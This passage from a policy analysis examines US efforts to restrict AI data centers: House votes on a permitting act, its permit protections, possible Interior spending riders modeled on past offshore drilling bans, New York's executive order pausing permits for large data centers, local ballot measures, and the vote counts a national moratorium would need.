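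Section 2107 of the act, under the heading of ratepayer protection, contains the charge for large data centers that Edwards described. The charge gave Democrats who were nervous about data centers something to show their voters. The Associated Press, for example, reported that the law would "make sure data centers pay for the energy they use."

Every customer pays for the energy it uses, though. The dispute was over grid upgrades and higher market prices, and a charge for upgrades doesn't address the prices. How much the charge saves households will also depend on whether regulators let data centers recover the money later through credits, as Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would have allowed for upgrades to the wider network.

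Blum also described a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which will offer technical advice to local governments. A town with three employees could use an engineer's help to review a proposal for a 500 MW campus. But advice will not help residents if the town has already decided to approve the project, and it gives the town no new power to refuse.

### How the Democrats voted

Democratic support for the act extended beyond centrists in difficult districts. The 46 Democrats who voted for it included James Clyburn of South Carolina and Steny Hoyer of Maryland, both former members of the party's House leadership, and Lori Trahan, who revised the FRONTIER Act on AI. Josh Harder and Adam Gray of California had earlier sponsored the FREEDOM Act, a bill to protect energy permits from political interference, so they already had a reason to vote yes.

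Kathy Castor also voted yes, which is awkward for Pallone because she is the senior Democrat on his energy subcommittee. Six other Energy and Commerce Democrats did the same: Trahan, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, Scott Peters of California, Darren Soto of Florida, and Lizzie Fletcher and Marc Veasey of Texas. Opposition from five of the committee's Democrats, two fewer than voted yes, could sink a moratorium there next year.

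McGovern, Pallone, Pingree, Ocasio-Cortez and Jeffries were not among the 46. Three Democrats missed the vote, possibly including one or more of these five, but Jeffries and Pallone both criticized the bill that day and almost certainly voted no. Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, who rank just below Jeffries in the party's leadership, also voted against it.

Neither Jeffries nor Pallone made data centers his main objection. Jeffries said some of the changes to NEPA "have gone way too far and don't strike the right balance." Pallone said he feared the bill would give Immigration and Customs Enforcement a blank check to build a detention center in New Jersey and would threaten protected species along the state's coast. McGovern, Pingree and Ocasio-Cortez do not appear to have explained their votes publicly. This is a little surprising for McGovern and Pingree, who had stood outside the Capitol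 two weeks earlier and asked Congress to stop all data center construction.

### The vote as a guide to support for a moratorium

The 165 Democratic votes against BAAJA are a poor measure of support for a moratorium. Only 14 House members had cosponsored the moratorium bill by the end of August, and even a member who wanted many more data centers could have had many other reasons to vote against BAAJA. Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the Natural Resources Committee, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. The NAACP also opposed it. Tribal nations objected to new limits on their ability to protect sacred sites, according to Indianz.Com's *Roll Call* (2026), and the president of the National Congress of American Indians said that Congress had made a choice "at the expense of Tribal Nations."

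The 46 votes in favor are somewhat better evidence, because they were politically risky. Anger over data centers and electricity prices had just helped Democrats win the election, and Symons warned that Republicans would use a yes vote against them in 2028. Members who accepted that risk to get power projects built faster seem unlikely to vote to stop data centers a few months later.

A member who wants more wind power but thinks the grid cannot yet cope with data centers could consistently vote for new power lines now and for a pause on data centers until those lines are ready. Members could also vote for the act to restrain the industry, because it included a charge for large data centers. Castor has said she opposes a moratorium, but her vote for BAAJA alone would not have proved it.

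Union support for BAAJA is probably a bigger warning for McGovern. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, backed the act along with industry groups. A national moratorium would stop construction work that many of the federation's members want, including at sites already under way. Democrats who followed the unions on BAAJA would face the same pressure to reject a moratorium.

The Democrats newly elected in November did not take part in the vote. The party had 214 House members then and will have at least 260 in January. Several of the 46 will be gone, including Golden and Hoyer, who did not run again. The new members campaigned while data centers were a major issue, and two of them, Hamawy and Lawrence, joined McGovern's call before taking their seats. It is reasonable to expect the new caucus to be more hostile to data centers than the old one, but the roll call does not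 show how much more.

### Whether protected permits could block a later halt

Section 1401 of the act bars federal agencies from changing or revoking a private project's permits in a way that would "interfere with or prevent the construction or operation at normal capacity" of the project. It has several exemptions, including for court orders and for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation."

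Bookbinder thought the original version would put companies beyond the reach of the law. In his reading, the government could never tighten a project's federal permits, and any one of those permits would limit enforcement of every other federal law against the project. A federal permit to fill half an acre of wetland could then limit enforcement against an entire campus.

The Arnold & Porter lawyers read the revised section much more narrowly. They argued that inspecting a site or fining its owner doesn't change a permit, and that the exemption for applicable law lets the government adopt and enforce new laws that apply generally. Their reading of ordinary enforcement seems more plausible, but the exemption cannot be quite as broad as its wording. Agencies always act under some law, so read literally, the exemption would leave the prohibition with no effect, and judges try to avoid such readings.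 It will probably take several lawsuits to settle how much section 1401 forbids.

Section 1401 cannot stop Congress from passing a moratorium. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress can repeal an earlier law or make exceptions to it. The moratorium bill also forbids construction directly, without requiring any agency to revoke a permit. Most data centers on private land have few or no federal permits for section 1401 to protect.

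A developer could still argue that the moratorium did not apply to its project. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has repealed a law without mentioning it, so a judge might try to give effect to both laws by exempting projects that already had federal permits. The current moratorium bill doesn't address this because Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wrote it before BAAJA existed. When they reintroduce the bill, they could fix this by adding that the halt applies "notwithstanding" section 1401. Pallone should do the same in any bill on gas turbine pollution if he wants the new limits to cover sites that already have permits.

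Section 1401 is a much bigger obstacle for a president who wants to act alone. Suppose a Democrat wins in 2028 but Congress will not pass a moratorium. Before BAAJA, the new president could have told the Interior Department to look for grounds to revoke approvals for data centers on public land, and the government might have won some of the lawsuits that developers would have filed. BAAJA forbids most revocations, so the president would now have a weaker case and might be able to do little more than refuse new applications.

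Protected permits could also make a moratorium more expensive. If Congress had promised to protect a developer's permit, the developer could more easily show under the *Penn Central* test that a halt had upset the expectations on which it had based its investment.

On public land, a developer with a lease might also sue for breach of contract. In 1990 Congress temporarily barred the Interior Department from approving oil exploration off North Carolina, where two companies had paid $156 million for leases. The Supreme Court ruled in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000) that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money. The companies won largely because their leases did not subject them to new statutes of that kind. The Trump administration will write the terms of any data center leases it grants before January 2029, and those terms could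 easily favor the developers.

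## What House appropriations bills could stop

The House could try to stop the Interior Department from granting those leases by adding a rider to the department's yearly spending bill. A rider would give the House some leverage that the moratorium bill lacks. If Trump vetoed the moratorium bill, companies would keep building, but vetoing the spending bill would shut down most of the department unless Congress passed other funding. He would have to decide whether data centers on public land were worth risking a shutdown.

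An appropriations rider only controls how the government spends money, so it can stop an official from signing a lease but can't stop a company from building on land it already owns.

### What a rider can say

Most riders begin "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and then name the forbidden activity. Republicans used this wording in June 2026 to try to stop the EPA from developing or issuing assessments of chemicals' toxicity, according to *House Appropriations Full Committee Markup* (2026), notes on the Interior bill by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. The program that produces the assessments would still exist.

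Officials who spend money that Congress has withheld violate the Antideficiency Act and can lose their jobs or face criminal charges, though prosecutions are extremely rare. Courts have also enforced riders. Since 2014 one has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, and in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not pursue people who had fully complied with those laws. Neighbors of a proposed data center could probably enforce a rider too, by suing the agency that approved the site. That would be an advantage over the moratorium bill, which gives them no right to sue the builder.

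House Rule XXI forbids members from making new law in a general spending bill. They may withhold money but may not give officials new duties. They could therefore bar the Interior Department from spending money to lease public land for data centers. But they probably could not exempt leases that the department first found would not raise local power bills, because no law now requires it to make that finding.

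The rule is a weak obstacle for a united majority, because the House can waive it. A 2026 resolution from the House Rules Committee waived all objections under the rule to the text of one of the four bills it covered. McGovern will probably chair that committee from January, so he could help a data center rider more directly than he could help the moratorium bill. With a waiver, the House could attach the whole moratorium bill to a spending bill, but the Senate and the president would still have to accept it.

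### The offshore drilling bans

Congress used Interior spending bills to ban oil and gas leasing in parts of the ocean for 27 years in a row, from fiscal 1982 through fiscal 2008 (Hagerty 2011, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, Congressional Research Service).

The first offshore leasing ban, in the fiscal 1982 appropriations bill, covered only part of the Pacific region. James Watt, President Ronald Reagan's first Interior secretary, had wanted to lease areas off central and northern California, and the state's members of Congress objected. The bill passed a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, and Reagan signed it anyway. This is encouraging for Pingree, who would also need the signature of a president who favors the projects she wants to block.

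The bans then expanded unevenly. The area they closed was 35 million acres in 1983, 54 million in 1984, only 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million by 1990. Every bill from fiscal 1989 onward covered parts of the Atlantic, the Pacific, the Gulf of Mexico and Alaska. In 2003 Congress dropped the ban in Alaska's North Aleutian Basin because the state's delegation asked it to.

Oil companies plan offshore projects over five years or more, and Hagerty found that a ban whose boundaries could change every year disrupted many of these projects. Many projects never went ahead, and some companies that already held leases sued to make the government buy the leases back.

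The bans expired on 30 September 2008 because Congress did not renew the riders in that month's stopgap spending bill. Democrats controlled both chambers, but they gave way with gasoline at around $4 a gallon. *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* (Humphries, 2008) noted that August that crude oil prices had nearly doubled in a year and reached record levels. In July, President George W. Bush had lifted a separate presidential ban that his father imposed in 1990. Congress left the riders out again in March 2009, when Barack Obama was president and Democrats could have restored them.

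A ban on leasing in much of the eastern Gulf of Mexico survived, because Congress had put it in a separate law in 2006 with an end date of 2022. A rider is easier to pass than a law like that, but its supporters have to get it passed again every year. Still, the riders had effects after they expired. By May 2011 the Interior Department had held no lease sales in the areas they had covered.

The offshore drilling precedent fits data centers on public land fairly well, but not those on private land. The federal government owns the seabed beyond state waters, so no company could drill there without a federal lease. A data center developer who can't get public land can usually buy private land instead.

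### The federal actions that need yearly money

Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior spending bill, which carried the drilling bans. The bill also funds the EPA and the Forest Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Interior, EPA Spending Bill Gets House Appropriators’ Approval* (2026). As chair, she would write the first draft and could include a rider from the start, and opponents would need a majority to remove it. She would need the agreement of Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the full Appropriations Committee, and probably of the party's leaders.

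Several of the federal decisions that affect data centers belong to other subcommittees:

| Federal action | Agency | House subcommittee | Likely effect of a rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases and rights of way on public land | Bureau of Land Management, Forest Service | Interior and Environment | Stops new approvals |
| Air pollution permits and rules | EPA | Interior and Environment | Small, because states issue most permits |
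| Leases on Energy Department sites | Energy Department | Energy and Water | Stops new leases |
| Permits to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Energy and Water | Stops sites that can't avoid wetlands |
| Loans and loan guarantees | Energy Department | Energy and Water | Makes some projects more expensive |
| Leases on military bases | Defense Department | Defense | Stops new leases |

In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, as places for companies to build AI data centers. Though few, these sites matter because they have a lot of land and, in some cases, good access to power. A rider could stop the department from signing further leases, but it could not easily undo those it had already signed.

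A ban on Energy Department loans would matter less. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that is meant to supply Microsoft's data centers. The loan made the project cheaper, but Microsoft's suppliers are generally rich enough to borrow elsewhere.

Wetland permits are one of the few federal controls that apply to private land. The Energy and Water bill funds the Army Corps program that issues them (Congress Docket, *On Agreeing to the Amendment*, 2025). But a developer can often move a building to avoid a wetland, and the Supreme Court greatly reduced the number of wetlands under federal protection in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023).

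EPA grants help states pay for issuing air permits. Rep. Mike Simpson of Idaho, the subcommittee's Republican chair, defended the grants in June against a colleague who wanted to cut them by more than $1 billion, and Pingree supported him. She could try to forbid states from using the grants to process data center permits, but states could pay for that work with the fees they charge developers.

### Testing a sample rider on two projects

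The following rider is an illustration and not part of any bill:

> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to issue or approve a lease, right-of-way or other authorization to build a data center with a peak electricity demand of more than 20 megawatts on land administered by the Bureau of Land Management or the Forest Service.

If the rider became law in the Interior bill for fiscal 2028 while Project Beehive was still waiting for approval, the Bureau of Land Management would have to stop work on approving the project's data centers. Valar Atomics, the company behind the proposed complex of reactors and data centers near Price, Utah, could not build the data centers on public land without that approval, so the rider would block them there until it expired.

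Valar could get around the sample rider in two ways. The rider covers data centers but not reactors, so the company could seek permission for the reactors alone and put the data centers on private land nearby. The Interior Department could also approve the whole project before the rider took effect, and BAAJA's permit protections would then make the approval difficult to revoke. A tougher rider could forbid spending on any later permission the project needed, such as approval to start construction, but BAAJA would give Valar grounds to fight it in court.

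An opponent could also object under Rule XXI that the sample's 20 MW threshold gives officials a new duty by making them work out each site's peak demand. A developer normally states the demand in its application, so the objection might fail, but a waiver of the rule would be safer. Pingree would need a waiver if she extended the ban to money from "any other Act" to stop the department from using funds it had received elsewhere.

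Now suppose a company is building a 500 MW AI campus on farmland it owns in Ohio. The county has approved the site, the state has issued an air permit, and a local utility will supply the power under state rules. The site has no wetlands, and no federal official has to approve anything, so the rider has no effect and construction continues. Stricter wording wouldn't help, because there is no federal spending on the project to cut off. Far more data centers are like this one than like Beehive.

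### The amendments that Democrats tried in 2026

Rep. Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, offered a data center rider to the Interior bill on 3 June 2026. It would have barred the EPA from spending money on its proposal to let developers start construction before they get air permits. Escobar told the committee that, under the proposal, a company would need a permit only before it built the parts that emit pollution (*Congresswoman Escobar Speaks on Meta Data Center, Drunk Driving During Appropriations Markup*). The company could therefore spend millions of dollars on a site before the public could comment.

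Escobar's home city, El Paso, already had three data centers under construction in its region and another planned on a military base. She worried that their gas turbines would push the city's air pollution above federal limits. She also complained that Meta, which was building one of the centers, had refused to come to a town hall. Republicans rejected the amendment, according to *US Rep. Escobar's proposed amendment to block data center policy rejected* (Lopez, 2026).

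Her amendment would have kept the existing order, in which the permit and the public comments come before construction, but it would not have stopped any data center from being built. It had to take effect before the EPA finished its rule, since denying the agency money afterward would not repeal the rule. Pingree could revive the amendment in 2027 if the rule is still pending. In September, PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) described an EPA plan that could make it harder for people to learn about and comment on proposed data centers. Pingree might also want to block that plan.

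The committee did accept some milder language. On 20 May it added a bipartisan amendment to the Energy and Water bill by voice vote, mostly changing the report that accompanies the bill, according to APPA, the trade association for publicly owned utilities. The report directs the Energy Information Administration to plan how to collect data on data centers' electricity use. The amendment also asked the Energy Department to look at data centers' effects on water and the grid. Agencies usually follow such reports, but the reports are not law, and this one would not stop data center construction.

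Language added to the Defense bill in June requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Members also filed data center amendments for the House debate on the Energy and Water bill, but *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon 2026) doesn't describe them. In June, the Armed Services Committee rejected a data center amendment to the annual defense policy bill (Picon and Davidson 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). No one appears to have proposed a rider to halt data center construction in general.

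Pingree's record on riders is mixed. At the June markup she objected to "dozens of poison pill riders" in the Republican bill and complained that one amendment changed the law on mining claims when members were supposed to stick to funding. But she also proposed a rider to stop Trump from building a triumphal arch in Washington, which failed 24 to 32. Other Democratic amendments would have blocked oil drilling off California and Florida, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican Giveaway to Corporate Polluters Raises Utility Bills and Energy Prices* (2026). She evidently doesn't object in principle to using a spending bill this way, though Republicans would surely quote her June objections against her.

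Democrats will have a majority on the committee in January, so they should win party-line votes like these. Restrictions on public land are also the easiest for them to agree on, because a rider there would not cancel construction jobs already under way on private sites. Even so, committee members James Clyburn and Josh Harder voted for BAAJA.

### When a rider could become law

Congress has not finished its spending bills for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee had approved all 12 by late June, but most still awaited a vote in the full House at that point. The committee passed the Interior bill 35 to 27 along party lines (Bogardus, *Republicans reject renewable energy, data center amendments to Interior-EPA bill*, 2026). The bill was on the House calendar in June (wtfvote.us, *Department of the Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Appropriations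 Act, 2027*, 2026) and does not appear to have moved since.

The Senate was further behind. In mid-November its Appropriations Committee was still preparing a draft of the Defense bill for markup (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). Congress had postponed the fight over government funding until after the midterms (Kalra, *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, 2026) by passing a stopgap that expires on 11 December.

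On 7 December House Republican leaders were working on another stopgap funding bill, to run until 19 March, while Senate leaders wanted a much larger package that would also fund the government only into early 2027 (Rosenberg 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Either plan would leave the new Congress to finish the fiscal 2027 bills. Pingree's first real chance to pass a rider could therefore come by March, much earlier than in the usual budget calendar. A rider passed then would last only about six months, to 30 September 2027, unless Congress renewed it.

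The process for fiscal 2028 starts at about the same time. The president's budget is due on 1 February, though presidents often send it late. Subcommittees normally hold hearings in the spring, and the House can take up spending bills from 15 May. In 2026 the committee voted on the Energy and Water bill on 20 May and the Interior bill on 3 June, so Pingree's Interior bill might get a committee vote in early June 2027.

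Fiscal 2028 begins on 1 October 2027, but Congress nearly always fails to finish its appropriations bills on time and passes a stopgap. Stopgaps usually keep the previous year's riders in force. If Democrats got a data center rider into the fiscal 2027 bill, Republicans would have to negotiate to remove it. A rider first added in the fiscal 2028 bill might not take effect until early 2028, and it would expire on 30 September 2028, about five weeks before the presidential election.

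The Senate is likely to weaken whatever the House passes. Pingree said in June that the Republican bill had gone back to the "partisan playbook" of the year before, when the two parties eventually agreed on a full-year bill. House majorities often put riders in their first version and drop them in negotiations. Democrats will face the same pressure to drop theirs, because the final bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

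### What a shutdown threat could win

House Democrats could refuse to pass any spending bill without a data center rider. If neither side gave way before funding ran out, the affected agencies would have to suspend nonessential work. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that agencies shut down from January until 3 February 2026, and that the Department of Homeland Security lost its funding again from 14 February to 30 April.

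A shutdown would be a poor way to stop data centers. The Interior Department might delay some applications, although in past shutdowns it has kept staff working on oil and gas permits. The campus in Ohio would be unaffected. Republicans had a similar problem in October 2013, when they shut down the government to block the Affordable Care Act. Most of the money for that law did not depend on yearly spending bills, and its insurance exchanges opened on the first day of the shutdown. Republicans gave up after 16 days, having won almost no concessions.

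Democrats did little better in the autumn of 2025, when they held out for 43 days to extend health insurance tax credits and got only the promise of a Senate vote. The credits expired, and renewing them is now one of the party's main aims. *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries has also repeatedly named Medicaid, the Iran war and tariffs as priorities for the new Congress. Data centers were not on his list. DeLauro has said she does not support forcing a shutdown even now, when activists want Democrats to use the deadline to limit spending on the Iran war.

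The dispute over Iran shows how a rider might succeed. On 12 November four senators, including Sanders, said that any short-term spending bill must bar Trump from using the money to continue the war. By 7 December lawmakers were discussing a deal that would bar spending on offensive operations unless Congress approved them, and give the Pentagon money for munitions. Many Republicans were open to it, Rosenberg reported, though the White House had not agreed. The Pentagon says it needs $45 billion for munitions, so Democrats have something to offer in return for the restriction.

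A data center rider would need a similar trade. For instance, Democrats might accept more money for oil and gas leasing in exchange for a one-year ban on data centers on public land. They could plausibly win that ban, or a version of Escobar's amendment, because Trump could sign either without slowing most of the buildout. He has far less reason to accept a national halt, and to force one, House Democrats would have to keep the government closed over a policy their own leaders have not endorsed.

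## New York's one-year pause and the local votes

New York's governor has already imposed a pause on large data centers without a legislative vote or a fight over spending. On 14 July 2026 Gov. Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order No. 62, directing the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing most permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. New York was the first state to do this. The order holds up permits that many developers need before they can build, but it doesn't forbid construction.

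### How the order works

DEC must hold applications for discretionary permits "in abeyance," neither approving nor rejecting them. A permit is discretionary if officials must use judgment in deciding whether to grant it. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes that developers can still get routine approvals such as registrations, which DEC issues to anyone who meets set conditions. A developer whose generators pollute little enough to need only a registration might therefore avoid the pause.

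The order covers any facility that stores or processes data around the clock and can consume 50 MW, whether or not anyone uses it for AI. Buildings on contiguous sites count as one facility. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium for universities. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider shrinking their projects below the threshold. A company could presumably also stay below it by building two 49 MW sites a few miles apart.

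A project already under way is exempt from the pause only if DEC had declared its permit application complete before 14 July. Having started construction does not exempt it, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). For example, a company might have laid foundations under a local building permit but not finished its application to run generators. It could continue the work its existing permits allowed, because the order does not affect local approvals, but it might end up with a building it couldn't power.

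The pause will end when the Department of Public Service, which works for the state's utility regulators, finishes a study of data centers' statewide effects. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The pause is usually called a "one-year pause", but the order sets no deadline, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted on the day Hochul signed it. The one-year limit in Hochul's press release is her estimate.

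The order also gave state agencies smaller tasks. The state's development agency had until 12 September to publish guidance for towns that bargain with developers over issues like local hiring and contributions to schools. DEC has until July 2027 to report on whether its rules for water withdrawals suit data centers. The Department of Public Service must consider creating a fund, paid for by data centers, that would finance grid improvements and insure other customers against projects that close early.

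### The bill Hochul did not sign

The legislature had passed its own moratorium on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both totals are just above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislators very rarely do so. The moratorium would last a year and apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, which the order does not.

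Hochul had not signed the bill by August and does not appear to have signed it since. One of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). An order is also easier to undo than a law, because a governor can withdraw it at any time.

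The two New York measures and the national moratorium bill differ on all the main points of design:

| | Hochul's order | New York legislature's bill | National moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | 50 MW and the need for a discretionary state permit | 20 MW and the need for a state permit | AI use "at scale," or more than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling |
| **Work in progress** | Can continue, but incomplete permit applications wait | Exempt if construction has started | Must stop |
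| **When it ends** | When the state finishes its study | After one year | When Congress has passed a long list of laws and expressly ends it |
| **Who enforces it** | DEC, by withholding permits | State agencies, by withholding permits | The energy secretary and the courts, with no set penalty |

Hochul's order is by far the easiest of these to enforce against a hostile developer. Building or operating without a required permit already breaks state law, so DEC only has to leave applications unprocessed. A president couldn't use the same method nationally because so few data centers need federal permits.

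Congress could more easily copy how New York's pause ends. State officials can end it by finishing a report, whereas ending the national halt would require a new law. The weakness is that officials also control the pace, so the pause would last three years if they took that long to finish the report.

### What has happened since July

The study is moving slowly. Regulators published a draft of its scope on 17 September, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*New York data center review will examine utility costs*, 2026). In a letter, 56 legislators asked for a longer comment period and hearings around the state (New York State Senate, *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment*, 2026). In early November, 24 groups, including the environmental law organization Earthjustice, complained that the draft dealt mostly with grid connections and neglected energy bills,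 air, water and noise (press release on readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!*, 2026).

Earthjustice then asked for a second technical conference. Speakers at the first, on 28 October, had assumed that the state would power new data centers with fossil fuels until 2035 or later, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). Earthjustice has reasonable grounds for wanting renewable power in the study. But a broader study takes longer, and groups that support the pause have little reason to object to the delay. The state still has to publish a draft study, take comments, hold a hearing and write the final version, so finishing by July 2027 looks optimistic.

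The amount of building the order has stopped is much harder to determine. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026), from a real estate news site, gave its $10 billion figure on the day of the signing, before the order could have had any measurable effect. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reported a prediction the next day. DEC does not appear to have published a count of the applications it is holding.

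According to the order, nearly 12 GW of data center requests were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May. That exceeds the capacity of all the data centers operating in Virginia, the largest market, which Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* put at 11.275 GW. Many of the requests are probably speculative or duplicates, so the full 12 GW can't be counted as halted. Inside Climate News judged that a pause would have mattered much more in a bigger market, such as Phoenix or Columbus.

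TeraWulf, which runs data centers and cryptocurrency mines, wants to build a data center of up to 300 MW at a former power plant in Lansing, beside Cayuga Lake. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported in July that the order would affect the project. In a November press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), local opponents still called this unclear. Whether the order applies depends on which state permits the project needs and whether any application was complete in time.

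TeraWulf is still pursuing its project. In November it reduced its plan from four buildings to one, with a closed cooling system that would not routinely draw water from the lake or discharge into it, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). The new design responds to complaints about the lake and could also reduce the number of discretionary permits the project needs. TeraWulf plans to submit updated studies to the town in February.

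The town may stop the project before the state does. On 18 November Lansing's board voted 3 to 2 to bar data centers and cryptocurrency mines. But under New York law, the owners of 20 percent of the affected land can file a protest that raises the required majority to three-fourths, and TeraWulf's representative delivered one before the vote. If the protest is valid, the ban needed four of the five votes and failed. *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reports that the company has also sued the town over public records and open meetings. No company appears to have sued over Hochul's order.

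The other proposal is at STAMP, an industrial park in western New York, where the hydrogen company Plug Power has agreed to sell land to Stream Data Centers for $142 million. The day after Hochul signed the order, Plug Power's chief executive said the sale would go ahead, with a final deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). If the sale closes, that will be decent evidence that at least one developer thinks it can wait out the pause.

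The industry seems to worry more that others will copy New York's order than about the order itself. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) that the real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent." Sanders was pleased for much the same reason, saying that an idea people had recently dismissed as radical was entering the mainstream.

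### The record in other states

State legislatures have so far been reluctant to set that precedent. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Long and Webb cited. Only New York's and Maine's had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed. Legislators in the other 13 states had not necessarily voted the bills down, since most state bills die without a vote. Dozens of towns and counties in both Republican and Democratic states had adopted their own pauses.

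Texas, one of the largest data center markets, could soon matter more than New York. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, had called on outgoing Gov. Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The next regular session starts in January, shortly before Hinojosa takes office, so the main reason for a stopgap will be gone. She may well ask for the restrictions directly, which would bring Texas closer to Pallone's plan than to McGovern's.

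### The November ballot measures

Voters were much less hesitant than legislators. On 3 November, 41 local measures about data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters decided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026).

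The questions varied a lot. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a website that tracked the measures, lists these types:

- outright bans, and caps on a data center's size in megawatts
- referendums on zoning for a particular site
- votes on agreements with developers
- requirements that voters approve a project before it goes ahead
- advisory questions, which bind nobody

A "yes" vote meant restricting data centers in some places and allowing them in others, yet voters took the same side on data centers almost everywhere. This makes the result more convincing, because people voting "no" on anything unfamiliar would have produced mixed outcomes.

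*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) pointed to voters' anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentioned energy bills, along with land use and local control. These complaints are all local, and none is about the dangers of AI itself, which are Sanders's main concern.

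The 41 places are also far from a random sample. Data center questions usually reach the ballot because a developer has proposed a project and residents have organized against it, so the same measures might have received less support in towns where nobody is planning to build. None of the measures concerned a national halt, and someone who votes to keep a data center out of their own town may be happy for the company to build it in another state.

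### Whether local pauses push projects next door

Supporters of a national rule worry about this "collective action problem," as the AI Now Institute calls it. A town that refuses a data center can still end up with much of the cost and none of the tax revenue, so even a reluctant town has a reason to approve one.

States face the same problem. If a developer moved a 300 MW project to Pennsylvania because of New York's pause, the data center would buy its power in the mid-Atlantic market, which also supplies New Jersey. New York's pause could then raise electricity bills for households in Pallone's district.

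There is little evidence that a pause drives projects to other states. The institute relies mainly on the project that moved from Memphis to Mississippi, and no developer appears to have announced that it is leaving New York because of the order. The lack of announcements isn't strong evidence against displacement, since companies seldom say which sites they rejected or why. Companies also care a great deal about how soon they can get power, so some projects that leave a state after a pause would have left anyway.

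The usual reply is that states can tailor rules to their own conditions. New York's order is a fair example, since it uses permits the state already issues and exempts the state's own research computers. Texas has its own power grid, and a water rule that makes sense in Arizona might be pointless near Lake Erie.

This reply is stronger for some harms than for others. States can deal with noise and most water problems by themselves. They have much less control over power prices in a regional market or smoke from another state, and a dangerous AI model is just as dangerous if it is trained in another state.

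States also compete for these projects, which gives them a reason to write rules that suit developers. Ruddock cited a projection by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost about $3.3 billion. But Texans have just elected a governor who wanted to pause construction, so voters can evidently push states to restrict data centers instead.

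The AI Now Institute recommends letting states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones. That would satisfy New York, but not a state that has plenty of electricity and wants the data centers.

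## The votes in the House, the Senate and against a veto

Hochul paused data center permits in New York with her own signature. A national moratorium would have to pass the House and the Senate and then survive Trump's likely veto. House Democrats have enough seats to pass one on their own, but few of them have publicly supported a halt.

Ocasio-Cortez's bill had 14 cosponsors at the end of August. At least two of those on the official record, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey and Steve Cohen of Tennessee, did not run again. Without those two, 12 remain, and Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone, Pingree and the two newcomers, Hamawy and Lawrence, bring the total to 17. *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Maxwell Frost of Florida also favored a pause. They would bring the total to 19 if neither is already among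 the 14 cosponsors. In the Senate, the known supporters are Sanders and Josh Hawley.

| Stage | Votes needed | Votes missing if all Democrats say yes | Votes missing with known supporters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | None (42 to spare) | 199 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 | 58 |
| House veto override | 290 | 30 | 271 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 11 | 65 |

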